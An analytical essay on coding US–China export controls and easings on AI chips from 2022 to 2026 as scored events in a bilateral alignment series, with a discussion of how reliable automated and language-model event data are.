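The series begins on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required licences for advanced chips going to China, and for computers containing them, with a presumption of denial for most applications. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and supercomputers, tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, and required Americans to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China.

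BIS cited China's military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance as reasons for the rule. Fan and colleagues' convention for broad controls places the rule under code 163. It gets one row and an illustrative score of −7.0, the middle of the range suggested earlier for a chip control on all of China. Every other restriction in the list gets the same score, because the published scores are too coarse to distinguish a severe chip rule from a milder one.

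BIS has revised these controls many times, and a revision should get a new row only if it changes what China can obtain. The next major revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was published that October and took effect on 17 November. It gets a row because it changed the technical limits that decide which chips need a licence and extended the controls to more destinations. In April 2024, BIS issued another rule to correct "inadvertent errors" in the 2023 rules. This correction gets no row, although software that counts official notices might well add one.

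BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, from January 2025, is harder to score. It required chip factories to do more to show that a customer's chip falls outside the controls. This probably stopped some sales to China, but its main purpose was to enforce an existing ban, so it gets a note and no score.

### One blacklisting or 140

On 2 December 2024, BIS issued two rules together. One was *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The law firm Thompson Hine lists its main contents as controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software, and high-bandwidth memory (a component of AI chips). The other rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

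The December 2024 blacklisting should be recorded as one row. Fan and colleagues gave a single row to the 42 companies blacklisted earlier that year, and an AI series has to follow the same rule as its baseline. Their seven US–China acts for 2024 have a mean of −2.4. Adding the December blacklisting as one act at −7.0 lowers the mean to −3.0. Adding it as 140 acts lowers the mean to −6.8 and leaves the other seven acts with little effect on it.

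The 140 names also represent fewer than 140 companies. At least eight are parts of Naura, a Chinese maker of chip equipment, and eleven are parts of Skyverse, which makes inspection tools. Two of the listed organisations are in South Korea, one is in Japan and one is in Singapore.

Counting names would miss the effect of the rule that BIS issued on 29 September 2025. The rule extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, which restricted a great many companies without naming them. It covers every industry, but it belongs in an AI series because it widened all the chip blacklistings already in force. It gets one row too, and the number of organisations affected, where known, can go in a note.

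The two rules of December 2024 get separate rows because they are separate documents, just as Fan gave separate rows to the agreements signed in 1972. This is somewhat arbitrary, since BIS called the blacklisting part of a larger effort that included the other rule, and the 2022 rule covered at least as much in one document. But counting documents takes little judgment, so two coders working separately should reach the same total.

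### Which date to use

China's reply to the two rules is the clearest case of reciprocity in the list. On 3 December 2024, its commerce ministry banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms makers use, and of some very hard materials. WorldECR's *China hits back as US adds 140 companies to Entity List* (2024) describes the new limits as a response to the blacklisting. The ban names its target and covers a whole country, so it is coded 163 and scores −7.0.

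The American blacklisting took effect on 2 December but appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, only on 5 December. An analyst who dated the rule by its publication would wrongly record China as having moved first. Some of the requirements did not apply until 31 December.

The October 2022 rule is also hard to date because it took effect in three stages, on 7, 12 and 21 October, and appeared in the Federal Register on 13 October. It helps to record both the day the government announced each act, to show who moved first, and the day any part of it first took effect, to determine which year's average includes it.

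### Rules that name no country

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which required a licence to send advanced chips "to any end user in any destination". The same requirement applied to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced AI models. One aim was to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through subsidiaries in other countries.

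The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. That month, after protests from industry and American allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally removed most of it only in November 2026.

One workable test counts a control as an act toward the other country if its text singles out that country or its companies, or if the two governments later bargain over it. The worldwide rule meets neither condition, because its new licence requirement applied to everyone, China already needed licences for these chips, and BIS dropped the rule for reasons other than bargaining with China. The rule and its withdrawal therefore stay in the log without scores. Scoring them would add two large acts to 2025 for a rule that hardly anyone had to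 obey.

China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and in chipmaking machines, also name no country. In April 2025, two days after Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began to require licences for seven of the metals. On 9 October it announced a much wider package, part of which took effect at once. The package covered some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths and required special reviews for uses in advanced chips and military AI.

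Both sets of controls pass the second part of the test, since they came up in the trade deal that Trump and Xi reached that autumn. But the April controls were a response to tariffs and had no particular connection with AI, so they belong in the general US–China series. The October package mentions chips and AI directly, so it gets a row here, at −7.0.

### Reversals and the truce of 2025

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for China, weak enough to stay within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia by letter that exporting it would require a licence. The government did not publish a rule, so the public learned of the change from Nvidia's filing to investors, and a log compiled only from the Federal Register would miss it.

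Washington reversed its April restriction on the H20 in July, and in August it began to grant licences after Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 per cent of the revenue. The H20 therefore has two rows, a restriction in April and an easing in August. After the easing, Chinese companies could buy roughly what they could in March. A series starting in May 2025 would include only the easing.

Trump announced in December 2025 that he would also allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. The list records an easing on the day it takes effect, so this one falls in 2026. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials would review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case from 15 January, instead of presuming denial. The conditions include independent testing in the United States, enough supply for American customers, and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold for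 use in the United States.

The H200 rule is a concession compared with the month before, but the restriction it eased is still severe compared with four years earlier. Nvidia could generally sell its best chips to Chinese companies without a licence until late August 2022, when Washington imposed a licence requirement by letter. The rule may also have done little for trade. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s.

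The truce produced three more easings in November 2025. China suspended its October package on rare earths and, in a separate announcement, its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The United States suspended the rule on half-owned companies. The deal itself has no row because it was a promise to take these steps. China's promise to end its retaliation against American chipmakers stays in a note until an analyst can establish when Beijing dropped a specific measure.

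All three suspensions were due to expire in November 2026. Renewing one would not change what either side can buy, so it would need no row, but a restriction coming back into force would be a new act.

The standard weight of +7.0 for easing an economic sanction seems too high here, because the H20 and H200 still need licences and the truce measures were suspended for only a year. An illustrative +5.0, the standard weight for easing an administrative sanction, suits all five easings better. The choice greatly affects the mean for 2025, which has three restrictions and four easings. The mean is about −0.1 with the easings at +5.0, but +1.0 with them at +7.0, which would make a year of threats and retaliation look mildly friendly.

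### China's draft and the American rule on remote access

On 16 October 2026, three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington, China published a draft revision of its catalogue of controlled technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI. The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require permission for the other 26. The banned technologies include the core technology of large AI models trained on sensitive national data.

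According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers running a restricted model abroad but exempts access through an application programming interface (API), the usual way for a company's software to use a model over the internet. American users could therefore keep using Chinese models through APIs.

The draft gets no score because it is not final and names no target. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes it as routine and not directed at any specific country. Governments often say this about their controls, so an analyst should apply the two-part test again when the final version appears. EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) adds that a separate registration rule took effect the same day. Although that rule is in force, nothing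 so far marks it as an act toward the United States.

A month later the United States closed a gap in its own controls. Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips had been renting time on them in other countries' data centres. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires exporters to have a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo.

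Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of computing power, or about 570 chips at the upper performance limit of the January rule on the H200. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

Software searching for "China" and "artificial intelligence" would miss this act because the announcement (BIS 2026) does not mention China and calls AI "super intelligence" throughout. The legal text makes the target clear enough, and Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, treats the rule as a restriction on China. It is coded 163 and scores −7.0.

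The document also added licence requirements for chips going to five other countries, among them Malaysia and Brazil. Those requirements are acts toward other governments, so they do not belong in a US–China series. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury had also led the American side in the New York talks on AI two months earlier, so the same department took part in both a cooperative act and a restrictive one.

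### Bills before Congress

In December 2026, Congress was close to writing chip controls into law through the annual defence bill. In October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing two versions, one passed by the House and one by a Senate committee. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three measures on chips, as Faisal reports:

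- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as strong as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips after export.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands, after giving allies 150 days to adopt similar controls.

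None of this gets a score yet, because a bill is a proposal by legislators, and the United States acts toward China only when the bill becomes law. Because the package is one document, it would then get one row, with an illustrative score of −7.0. BIS already presumes denial for chips above the January limits, so the main effect of the ban on Blackwell chips would be to stop the president from relaxing that policy for 18 months. The limits on equipment would probably change more than the chip ban would.

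*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing protested in July, before any vote, when the three measures were first moving into the defence bill. A coder who followed CAMEO strictly would score the protest at −2.0 and the bill at zero, so the data would show China's criticism but not the US action that prompted it. The protest has no row here, and neither does Austin's complaint in Singapore about Taiwan.

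### The log

All the scores are illustrative. Each date is when the act first took effect or, if it has not taken effect, when a government published it.

| Date | Actor and target | Act | Code | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | US to China | Licences for advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment | 163 | −7.0 |
| 17 November 2023 | US to China | New technical limits and more destinations | 163 | −7.0 |
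| 2 December 2024 | US to China | Controls on memory, equipment and software for chipmaking | 163 | −7.0 |
| 2 December 2024 | US to China | 140 organisations added to the Entity List | 172 | −7.0 |
| 3 December 2024 | China to US | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony | 163 | −7.0 |
| 13 January 2025 | US to all countries | Worldwide licences for chips and model weights | 163 | None (no single target, never enforced) |
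| April 2025 | China to all countries | Licences for seven rare earths | 163 | None (answered tariffs) |
| April 2025 | US to China | Licence requirement for the H20 | 163 | −7.0 |
| August 2025 | US to China | Licences granted for the H20 | 085 | +5.0 |
| 29 September 2025 | US to China | Entity List extended to half-owned companies | 172 | −7.0 |
| 9 October 2025 | China to US | Wider controls on rare earths | 163 | −7.0 |
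| November 2025 | China to US | October rare-earth controls suspended | 085 | +5.0 |
| November 2025 | China to US | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony suspended | 085 | +5.0 |
| November 2025 | US to China | Rule on half-owned companies suspended | 081 | +5.0 |
| 15 January 2026 | US to China | Case-by-case review for the H200 | 085 | +5.0 |
| 16 October 2026 | China to all countries | Draft controls on 23 AI technologies | None | None (draft) |
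| 19 November 2026 | US to China | Licences for chips that Chinese companies use remotely | 163 | −7.0 |
| December 2026 | US Congress | Three chip measures in the defence bill | None | None (not law) |

The log covers only the main acts. A full audit would add the August 2022 letter to Nvidia, several smaller rounds of blacklisting, and a licence requirement on chip-design software that Washington imposed in May 2025 and lifted in July.

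The log contains seven American restrictions and two Chinese ones, partly because it counts as restrictive only acts that limit the other side's access to technology. The United States has far more advanced chip technology to withhold, while China has more often restricted access to its market. In 2023, for example, China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American company, but the log excludes that ban. A comparison of how hostile the two governments have been over AI would need to include such measures.

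## Placing the AI acts in the US–China series

In Fan and colleagues' alignment scores, relations between the United States and China improved after Nixon's visit in 1972 and the start of full diplomatic relations in 1979. They stayed cooperative as trade grew through the 1990s and up to China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. The big fall, of about 0.26, came around the trade war of 2018, and tension over Taiwan has weighed on the score since. The effect of acts on AI can be compared with that fall. If a group of acts moves the score by 0.05, the change is about a fifth as large.

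### When relations turned

Other series show an earlier turn. The GDELT-based index that The China Story describes rose from 1.3 in 2010 to 2.5 in 2012, then more than halved during Barack Obama's second term, before any trade war. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *近40年中美地缘政治关系波动及背景解析*, totaled friendly and hostile acts separately for each month, using GDELT events from 1979 to 2016. They found that American hostility toward China grew late in Obama's presidency, but continued cooperation partly hid it. Plithides and Tsai date the break in the ICEWS record of Chinese acts toward the United States to August 2017, with a margin of error from late 2016 to the first week of 2018.

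Part of the disagreement probably comes from the alignment score, which carries earlier years forward and so changes direction later than a monthly average does.

The series also differ on whose conduct got worse. In The China Story's index, the score for Chinese conduct toward the United States fell further than the score for American conduct toward China in 2017 and 2018, and dropped below zero in 2020. Shen and colleagues found that months of severe conflict under Obama came more often from the American side. Over the whole period they studied, China tended to commit many small hostile acts and the United States fewer, larger ones. These findings cover different years, so both could be right.

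The levels are hardest to reconcile. Plithides and Tsai's weekly scores average +1.42 over 28 years, while Fan and colleagues' seven acts for 2024 average −2.43. A record of everything in the news includes a lot of routine contact and some events that aren't diplomacy. According to the PKU Analytics Lab for Global Risk Politics' *Risk Analysis*, the most widely reported event in GDELT's US–China data is a "consultation" between Wuhan and Chicago on 30 January 2020, with a score of +2.8 and 8,932 mentions. Given the date, the software was probably coding news about the coronavirus. An analyst can compare turning points across these series, but not levels.

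Tsinghua's monthly series has almost the same name as The China Story's, the Political Relationship Index, but is a different measure. Chevalier, Crozet and colleagues (2026), in *Trade under Tensions*, say it covers China's relations with 12 countries and uses a version of Goldstein's scale. According to *Geopolitical Turning Points and Macroeconomic Volatility*, the series is based on Chinese government and media coverage, so it records relations as China reports them. *Modeling U.S. Attitudes Toward China via an Event-Steered Multi-Agent Simulator* charts the values it uses without listing the numbers, and identifies the 2022 chip controls as a turn for the worse and the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023 as a turn for the better.

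### The missing years, 2025 and 2026

None of these series covers the autumn of 2026, and the alignment scores stop at 2024. Pang's GDELT extract, which charts monthly means for each direction, comes closest to the present. Chevalier and colleagues measure the share of negative press reports about two countries, but their data end in July 2025, before the truce that autumn.

Written accounts at least show how relations moved in 2025. Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump* describes American tariffs on China reaching 140 per cent at one point, before the truce of late October. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated spikes in tension and then some stabilisation late in the year. A single score for 2025 would average the spikes with the later stabilisation.

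That score would also carry a lot of weight. China Briefing's event list, which is used in *Modeling U.S. Attitudes*, has 34 events for 2024 and 90 for 2025. In a running alignment score that started from this list in 2021, the updating weight would be 0.32 for 2024 and 0.55 for 2025.

Event scores leave out bills until they become law, so a newspaper-based index might pick up hostility that an event series misses. Rogers, Sun and Sun (2024) publish a monthly index of this kind in *U.S.-China Tension* and find that it moves with the share of bills in Congress that they classify as anti-China.

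### Adding the AI acts of 2024

Fan and colleagues' list for 2024 omits the Geneva talks, the Lima statement and the three restrictions of that December. An analyst can add them using the illustrative scores from the two logs:

1. The seven published scores, with their total of −17.0, give an annual score of −0.243.
2. Geneva (+4.5) and Lima (+5.0) raise the total to −7.5. Spread over nine acts, that is an annual score of −0.083.
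3. The American chip controls, the blacklisting of 140 organisations and China's mineral ban, at −7.0 each, lower the total to −28.5. Spread over twelve acts, that is −0.238.

The alignment score also needs a history. Suppose it stood at −0.20 at the end of 2023, after many years with seven acts each. This is an assumption, and anyone doing the exercise in earnest can replace it with the actual value, since Xiang has announced the release of the scores for major countries. Under the assumption, the older acts together weigh as much as 16.3 new ones. The new alignment score is therefore:

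(16.3 × −0.20 + this year's total ÷ 10) ÷ (16.3 + number of acts this year)

With the seven published acts, this is (−3.27 − 1.70) ÷ 23.3, or −0.213.

| Acts counted for 2024 | Number | Total | Annual score | Updating weight | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | 7 | −17.0 | −0.243 | 0.30 | −0.213 |
| Plus Geneva and Lima | 9 | −7.5 | −0.083 | 0.36 | −0.159 |
| Plus the three December restrictions | 12 | −28.5 | −0.238 | 0.42 | −0.216 |

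Geneva and Lima raise the alignment score by 0.054, about a fifth of the trade-war fall. That is a large increase for one day of talks in Geneva that ended without a joint statement and one sentence about nuclear weapons in Lima. Adding the December restrictions cancels the whole increase. The final score almost matches the first because the five added acts happen to average −2.3, close to the −2.43 average of the published seven. An analyst who added only Geneva and Lima would conclude that 2024 was a better year than 2023, but adding all five acts would make it slightly worse.

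**Other scores for the talks.** The alignment score after step 2 is −0.173 if Geneva gets its standard weight (+2.5) and Lima gets the standard weight for an expression of accord (+3.4). It would be −0.137 if a generous coder treated Geneva as a negotiation (+7.0) and Lima as a formal agreement (+8.0), a difference of 0.036. Including the two acts even at the lower scores changes the result by 0.040, so including them matters slightly more than how they are scored.

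Schrodt's standard weights for the three December restrictions are −8.0, −5.0 and −8.0, which also total −21, so using them does not change the result. If each restriction is scored −5.0, the final alignment score is −0.195, and if each is scored −8.0, it is −0.226. If a coder enters the two American rules of 2 December as one package, the score is −0.198, and the year looks slightly better than the one before.

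If the alignment score had instead stood at −0.40 before 2024, the published list would produce −0.353 and the full twelve acts −0.331. Adding the five mostly hostile acts would raise the score because they are less hostile than the assumed history and give 2024 more weight relative to it.

These results all depend on how short the published list is. If it had 34 acts with the same average, Geneva and Lima would raise the annual score by 0.04 instead of 0.16. More happened in 2024 than the list records. Gupta (2024), in *Trump's Return Scrambles Outlook*, calls the year a paradox, in which numerous working groups met and produced results while relations kept their negative tendencies. Pacific Forum's chronology includes a sixth meeting of the financial working group and a Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese technology. An analyst who searches hard for AI acts but accepts the published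 list for everything else will overstate AI's share of the relationship.

### Two acts on one day in November 2026

On 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and favoured cooperation on AI safety (+3.4), and the American rule on remote access to chips took effect (−7.0). The day's average is −1.8, close to CAMEO's score of −2.0 for an official complaint. A reader who saw only the average would guess that one government had complained about the other.

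There is no published list of the year's other acts, so estimating the effect on the alignment score requires a further assumption. Suppose the score again stood at −0.20, with the same history, and seven acts on other subjects averaged −2.0. Without any AI acts, the score would stay at −0.20.

| AI acts added for 2026 | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.200 |
| Shenzhen only | −0.178 |
| Remote-access rule only | −0.221 |
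| Both acts of 19 November | −0.198 |
| Both, plus the New York talks and the September agreement | −0.155 |
| All of these, plus the easing for the H200 chip in January | −0.132 |

The two acts of 19 November cancel out almost exactly only because their average is so close to the assumed state of relations. Between two countries whose score and other acts were all neutral, the same pair would lower the score to −0.014. If Beijing confirmed the agreement on military AI that Bessent described and Shenzhen's score rose to +5.0, the result for the pair would be −0.192, still hardly any change.

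Together, the five AI acts raise the score by 0.068, enough for 2026 to count as a year of improvement by Fan and colleagues' threshold of 0.05. If the chip measures in the defence bill, with a value of −7.0, became law and took effect before the end of December, the score would be −0.151 and the improvement would be 0.049, just short of the threshold.

A monthly series would separate September from November, but any series that averages scores would still combine two acts on the same day. Plithides and Tsai describe a similar problem in their weekly data. A week of negotiations that ends in a broad trade agreement can have a lower average than a week in which the two governments only sign a narrow one, because reports of the talks lower the average. As a check, they repeated their analysis with weekly totals. The total for 19 November is −3.6, which is no more informative than the average.

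### A series for AI alone

Separating the AI acts from other events avoids having to decide how many of each to include. Fan and colleagues similarly split their data into economic and non-economic events, and into cooperative and conflictual ones, and found that better relations increased trade whichever part they used. But they had hundreds of thousands of events to divide, while the two AI logs contain 20 scored acts between October 2022 and early December 2026, and all the scores are illustrative.

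| Year | Acts | Average for words | Average for deeds | Average for all | AI alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | None | −7.0 | −7.0 | −0.700 |
| 2023 | 2 | +4.0 | −7.0 | −1.5 | −0.293 |
| 2024 | 5 | +4.8 | −7.0 | −2.3 | −0.247 |
| 2025 | 7 | None | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.109 |
| 2026 | 5 | +3.8 | −1.0 | +1.9 | +0.003 |

2024 is the only year with a published list to compare with. Acts on AI averaged −2.3 that year and the rest averaged −2.4, so the two governments seem to have treated each other about as badly over AI as over everything else. The comparison depends heavily on individual acts, though. Removing Lima lowers the AI average to −4.1, and removing one of the restrictions raises it to −1.1.

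The last column of the table is misleading if read alone. The score rises every year and ends at about zero, which makes the dispute over AI appear to have faded, but the main American controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024 were still in force in late 2026, along with a new one. Much of the rise comes from the five eased restrictions of 2025 and 2026. Without them, the score would have fallen to −0.421 in 2025 and ended 2026 at −0.197. The series also begins with a single act at −7.0, so almost any later act would have raised the score.

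### Words, deeds and directions

Averaging words and deeds separately shows that the change came from deeds. Every verbal act in the log scores between +3.4 and +5.0, so the average for words hardly moves and reflects only that the governments talked. The average for deeds stays at −7.0 for three years, then jumps in 2025, when the two sides began to ease restrictions.

This split can also be used without assigning scores. The PKU Analytics Lab for Global Risk Politics calculates a conflict index by adding the number of hostile deeds to half the number of hostile words, dividing the sum by the total number of acts and multiplying by 100. For the AI acts, the index is 100 in 2022, then 50, 60, 43 and 20.

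For the general list in 2024, the index is 57 with the seven published acts, 44 when Geneva and Lima are added, and 58 with all twelve. The alignment score swings in the same way, so the assigned scores did not create the swing. But friendly words count in full toward the total number of acts, so a government can lower the index by holding more meetings. The 2026 value of 20 comes from one restriction among five acts. Three of the five were only words, and one of the two deeds was the restriction.

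Averaging each direction separately shows a difference that the joint average hides. On 19 November 2026, the American average toward China was −1.8 and the Chinese average toward the United States was +3.4, because only Washington imposed a restriction. Over the whole period, with each joint act counted once in each direction, the averages are −0.6 for American acts and +2.1 for Chinese acts. Without the joint acts, they are −3.4 and −1.0. Some of the difference between the American and Chinese averages exists only because the log leaves out Chinese limits on market access.

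Chevalier and colleagues avoid splitting GDELT by direction because its software often misidentifies the actor and the target, a weakness that a human-checked log does not have.

Keeping the two directions separate would also let an analyst discount old American and Chinese acts at different rates. Shen and colleagues found that a hostile spell tended to last about four years in American conduct, which they connect with the election cycle, and about 16 months in Chinese conduct. The alignment score discounts both countries' acts at 30 per cent a year.

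The AI log has too few acts to support much of this. Its 20 acts fall in 13 of the 50 months from October 2022 to November 2026. The statistical models that Goldstein and Freeman used to study reciprocity in the Cold War need a steady flow of acts from each side, but the log has only four by China, two restrictions and two easings. An alignment score for those four would start at −0.70 in 2024, rise to −0.05 in 2025, and reach −0.04 in 2026 under the rule for empty years.

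With so few acts, it is better to plot each one as a separate mark, labelled with its actor and type, above the line for general US–China relations. Readers can then see both acts of 19 November and see that China's mineral ban came a day after the American controls of December 2024.

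## Testing whether the score can be trusted

A person has checked every act in the AI log, but the general US–China series beside it comes from software or a language model. Such a record can include acts that never happened and miss acts that did. Its precision is the share of recorded acts that are real, and its recall is the share of real acts that it records. Brandt and Sianan warn in *Measurement of event data from text* that users who don't understand how far coded events differ from actual ones risk drawing faulty conclusions.

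### The Wuhan–Chicago consultation

News reports support the suspicion that the Wuhan–Chicago "consultation" of 30 January 2020, the most widely reported event in Pang's GDELT extract, was really about the coronavirus. That day the CDC, the US public health agency, confirmed the first person-to-person spread of the new coronavirus in the United States (CDC, 2020). Santhanam (2020) reported in *First U.S. human-to-human spread of novel coronavirus confirmed* that a Chicago man had caught the virus from his wife, who had returned from Wuhan on 13 January.

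The extract lists another Wuhan–Chicago consultation on 24 January, the day CDC's *Second Travel-related Case of 2019 Novel Coronavirus Detected in United States* (2020) announced the wife's infection. Chicago Department of Public Health's *City of Chicago Announces First Local Patient with Travel-Related Case of 2019-Novel* said she had "recently returned to Chicago from Wuhan".

The software appears to have miscoded her trip as diplomacy. In the table of most-cited events from the PKU Analytics Lab for Global Risk Politics, every row from Chicago to Wuhan scores +1.9 and every row from Wuhan to Chicago scores +2.8. In Schrodt's table, those are the weights for making a visit and hosting one. This is an inference, because the lab's table shows neither the detailed codes nor the articles, but the dates and cities also match her trip.

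Ordinary features of machine coding would together produce the error. The software treats a city as an actor representing its country. It codes a verb of travel as a visit, and because it processes one sentence at a time, it doesn't use the rest of the article to determine that the subject is an illness. It then records the visit once in each direction, and each further article raises the number of mentions.

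The five Wuhan–Chicago rows together have 26,272 mentions. Ten of the twenty most-reported events in the extract fall in the nine days from 24 January to 1 February 2020, and nine of those ten are consultations with positive scores. Weighted by mentions, the ten events average +1.6, which would make the start of the pandemic look like a period of cooperation. A simple average counts each row once, so five false rows among tens of thousands make little difference.

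The tone of the articles is an easy way to spot scores that may be wrong. GDELT rates tone from −100 to +100, and the Wuhan–Chicago rows fall between −5 and −6.2, which is odd for a friendly visit. But a consultation between Washington and China on 10 May 2019 also has a negative tone, and governments do hold real talks when relations are bad. A mismatch between score and tone is therefore a reason to read the article, but not enough to justify deleting the row.

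### How many coded events are real

The virus rows could be unusual, so an analyst needs an error rate. In *Science*, Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) estimated one for protests by comparing GDELT and ICEWS with two databases that rely partly or wholly on human coders. If all four were recording the same protests in Latin America, their counts should rise and fall together. The correlation with the hand-coded record was only 0.22 for GDELT and 0.23 for ICEWS, and the two automated databases correlated with each other at 0.32. The databases agreed more over weeks or months than over days, and more during large surges such as the Venezuelan protests of early 2014.

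They then followed GDELT's links back to the news articles. Of 431,549 protest records, 344,481 had a working link. After filtering out duplicates and articles that were not about current protests, they had 113,932 events left, and a classifier judged just 49.5 per cent of those to be actual protests. A check of 1,000 records by people gave a similar result. Overall, they put the share of valid links that led to a true protest at 21 per cent. (The printed counts work out at about 16 per cent, so the published figure probably uses a different total.)

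ICEWS did much better. About 80 per cent of its events that passed a keyword filter were real protests, though up to a fifth of its records were duplicates. Some errors arise because words like "protest" have more than one meaning. In Singer's *Study*, David Lazer, who worked on the research, gives the example of a candidate "protesting" a rival's comments.

Duplicates distort an average when one kind of act is duplicated more often than others. Entering the 140 organisations blacklisted in December 2024 as separate events would distort it in the same way.

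The article gives these rates only for protests, although Wang and colleagues found similar problems in the other 19 CAMEO categories. An analyst can estimate a rate for diplomacy by drawing 100 consultations at random and reading their source articles. If 60 are real, the true share is probably between 50 and 70 per cent, which is precise enough to decide whether the category is usable.

### Checking the language model's events

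Language models invent far fewer events. Fan had six trained research assistants from Peking University audit 200 cases, each covering one pair of countries in one year, with two coders per case. The coders first searched for events without using AI or seeing the model's list, then reviewed the model's events with its scores hidden. The audit identified three of the 856 events as fabricated, including a 2006 visit to Angola by US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

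The model's yearly scores correlated with the coders' blind scores at 0.80, slightly higher than the correlation between the coders' own scores (0.76). When a coder and the model had found the same event, their scores for it correlated at 0.92. The model and the coders agreed much less on which events to include. The model listed 4.3 events per case and the coders 3.0, and by the published counts only about two in five of the coders' events had an exact or near match in the model's list.

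Coders had less than 75 minutes per case, so the model's longer list is not a fault in itself. But the audit covered only years in which the model had found something, and it cannot show what both the model and the coders missed. It also cannot detect hindsight, because the coders worked from present-day sources too.

To measure recall, Fan returned to the developments that other researchers had documented, such as wars, sanctions and alliances. The table compares four databases on 2,038 of these developments from 1995 to 2018. Phoenix is another automated database.

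| Database | Mean events per pair in a year with a documented development | Has an event in the expected direction | Same, for new sanctions only | Change in yearly score with documented conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | 3 | 91.7% | 83.6% | −1.47 |
| ICEWS | 372 | 86.9% | 90.0% | −0.48 |
| GDELT | 4,083 | 97.2% | 98.4% | −0.12 |
| Phoenix | 61 | 79.4% | 81.6% | −0.30 |

GDELT has the best recall, but recall is an easy test for a database of its size. With 4,000 events for a pair of countries in one year, the data are likely to include at least one hostile act even if the software missed the new sanction. The last column is more informative. In a year of documented conflict, Fan's yearly score falls by about 1.5 points relative to the pair's usual level, while GDELT's hardly changes. Fan suggests that routine reports dilute the automated averages, but says the comparison does not prove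 it.

For technology, the sanctions column is the most worrying, because Fan's database fails this test for about one new sanction in six. Even when it passes, the event it recorded may be a different act, because the test accepts any hostile event between the two countries from the year before the sanction to the year after. The United States and China quarrel so often that a database could pass for them even if it missed every chip control.

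### Repeating the run

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the scores are repeatable. They ran each of four models twice on the same cases, and the two sets of yearly scores correlated at 0.93. When they compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the three other models on 300 random cases, the correlation was 0.88. It fell to 0.82 for five prominent pairs, including the United States and China, whose relations are more volatile and take more judgment to score. At a correlation of 0.82, two sets of scores put on the same scale typically differ by about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with under 0.4 at 0.93.

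These correlations compare yearly averages, and two models can produce the same average from entirely different acts. In 2024, for example, the five AI acts missing from the published list have almost the same average score as the seven acts on it. A correlation also doesn't detect constant error. A model that scored every year two points too low would still correlate perfectly with one that scored every year correctly.

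Different models also learn from much the same material and search the same web. If most histories of a year leave out an event, every model will tend to leave it out too. Fan makes a similar point about shared errors and added the human audit for this reason.

Comparing the lists event by event is more useful. The analyst counts the acts that appear in both lists and divides by the number of distinct acts across the two. If one run lists seven acts, another lists eight, and five appear in both, the overlap is 5 ÷ 10, or 50 per cent. The analyst then checks both lists against government notices and readouts to find acts that both runs missed. The analyst should also save the lists, because companies change the models they offer. Fan treats his released database, rather than the model, as what others can reproduce.

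### Comparing the score with UN votes

The score has almost no correlation with the usual measure of political closeness. Researchers use votes in the UN General Assembly to place each country at an "ideal point" on a line, and the distance between two countries' points shows how differently they vote. Fan and colleagues ranked all pairs of countries each year by this distance and by their own score. After the 1960s, the correlation between the two rankings averages 0.06.

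Their explanation is that UN votes record countries' positions on world issues rather than relations between pairs of countries. This fits India and Pakistan, and also Greece and Turkey, which vote alike despite serious disputes over Cyprus and the Aegean. But a score made of random errors would also have almost no correlation with UN votes, so a few well-chosen pairs are not enough to show that the score can be trusted.

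A better test of the scores is whether a table of every country's relations with every other shows the same broad blocs as UN votes. Fan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in such a table, and measured how far apart countries are on those patterns. The correlation between these distances and the countries' distances in UN voting rose to 0.30 with one pattern and 0.38 with three.

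Random errors would not produce blocs that resemble the voting blocs, so the resemblance supports the explanation. It does not show how much of the remaining variation reflects real relations between pairs and how much is error.

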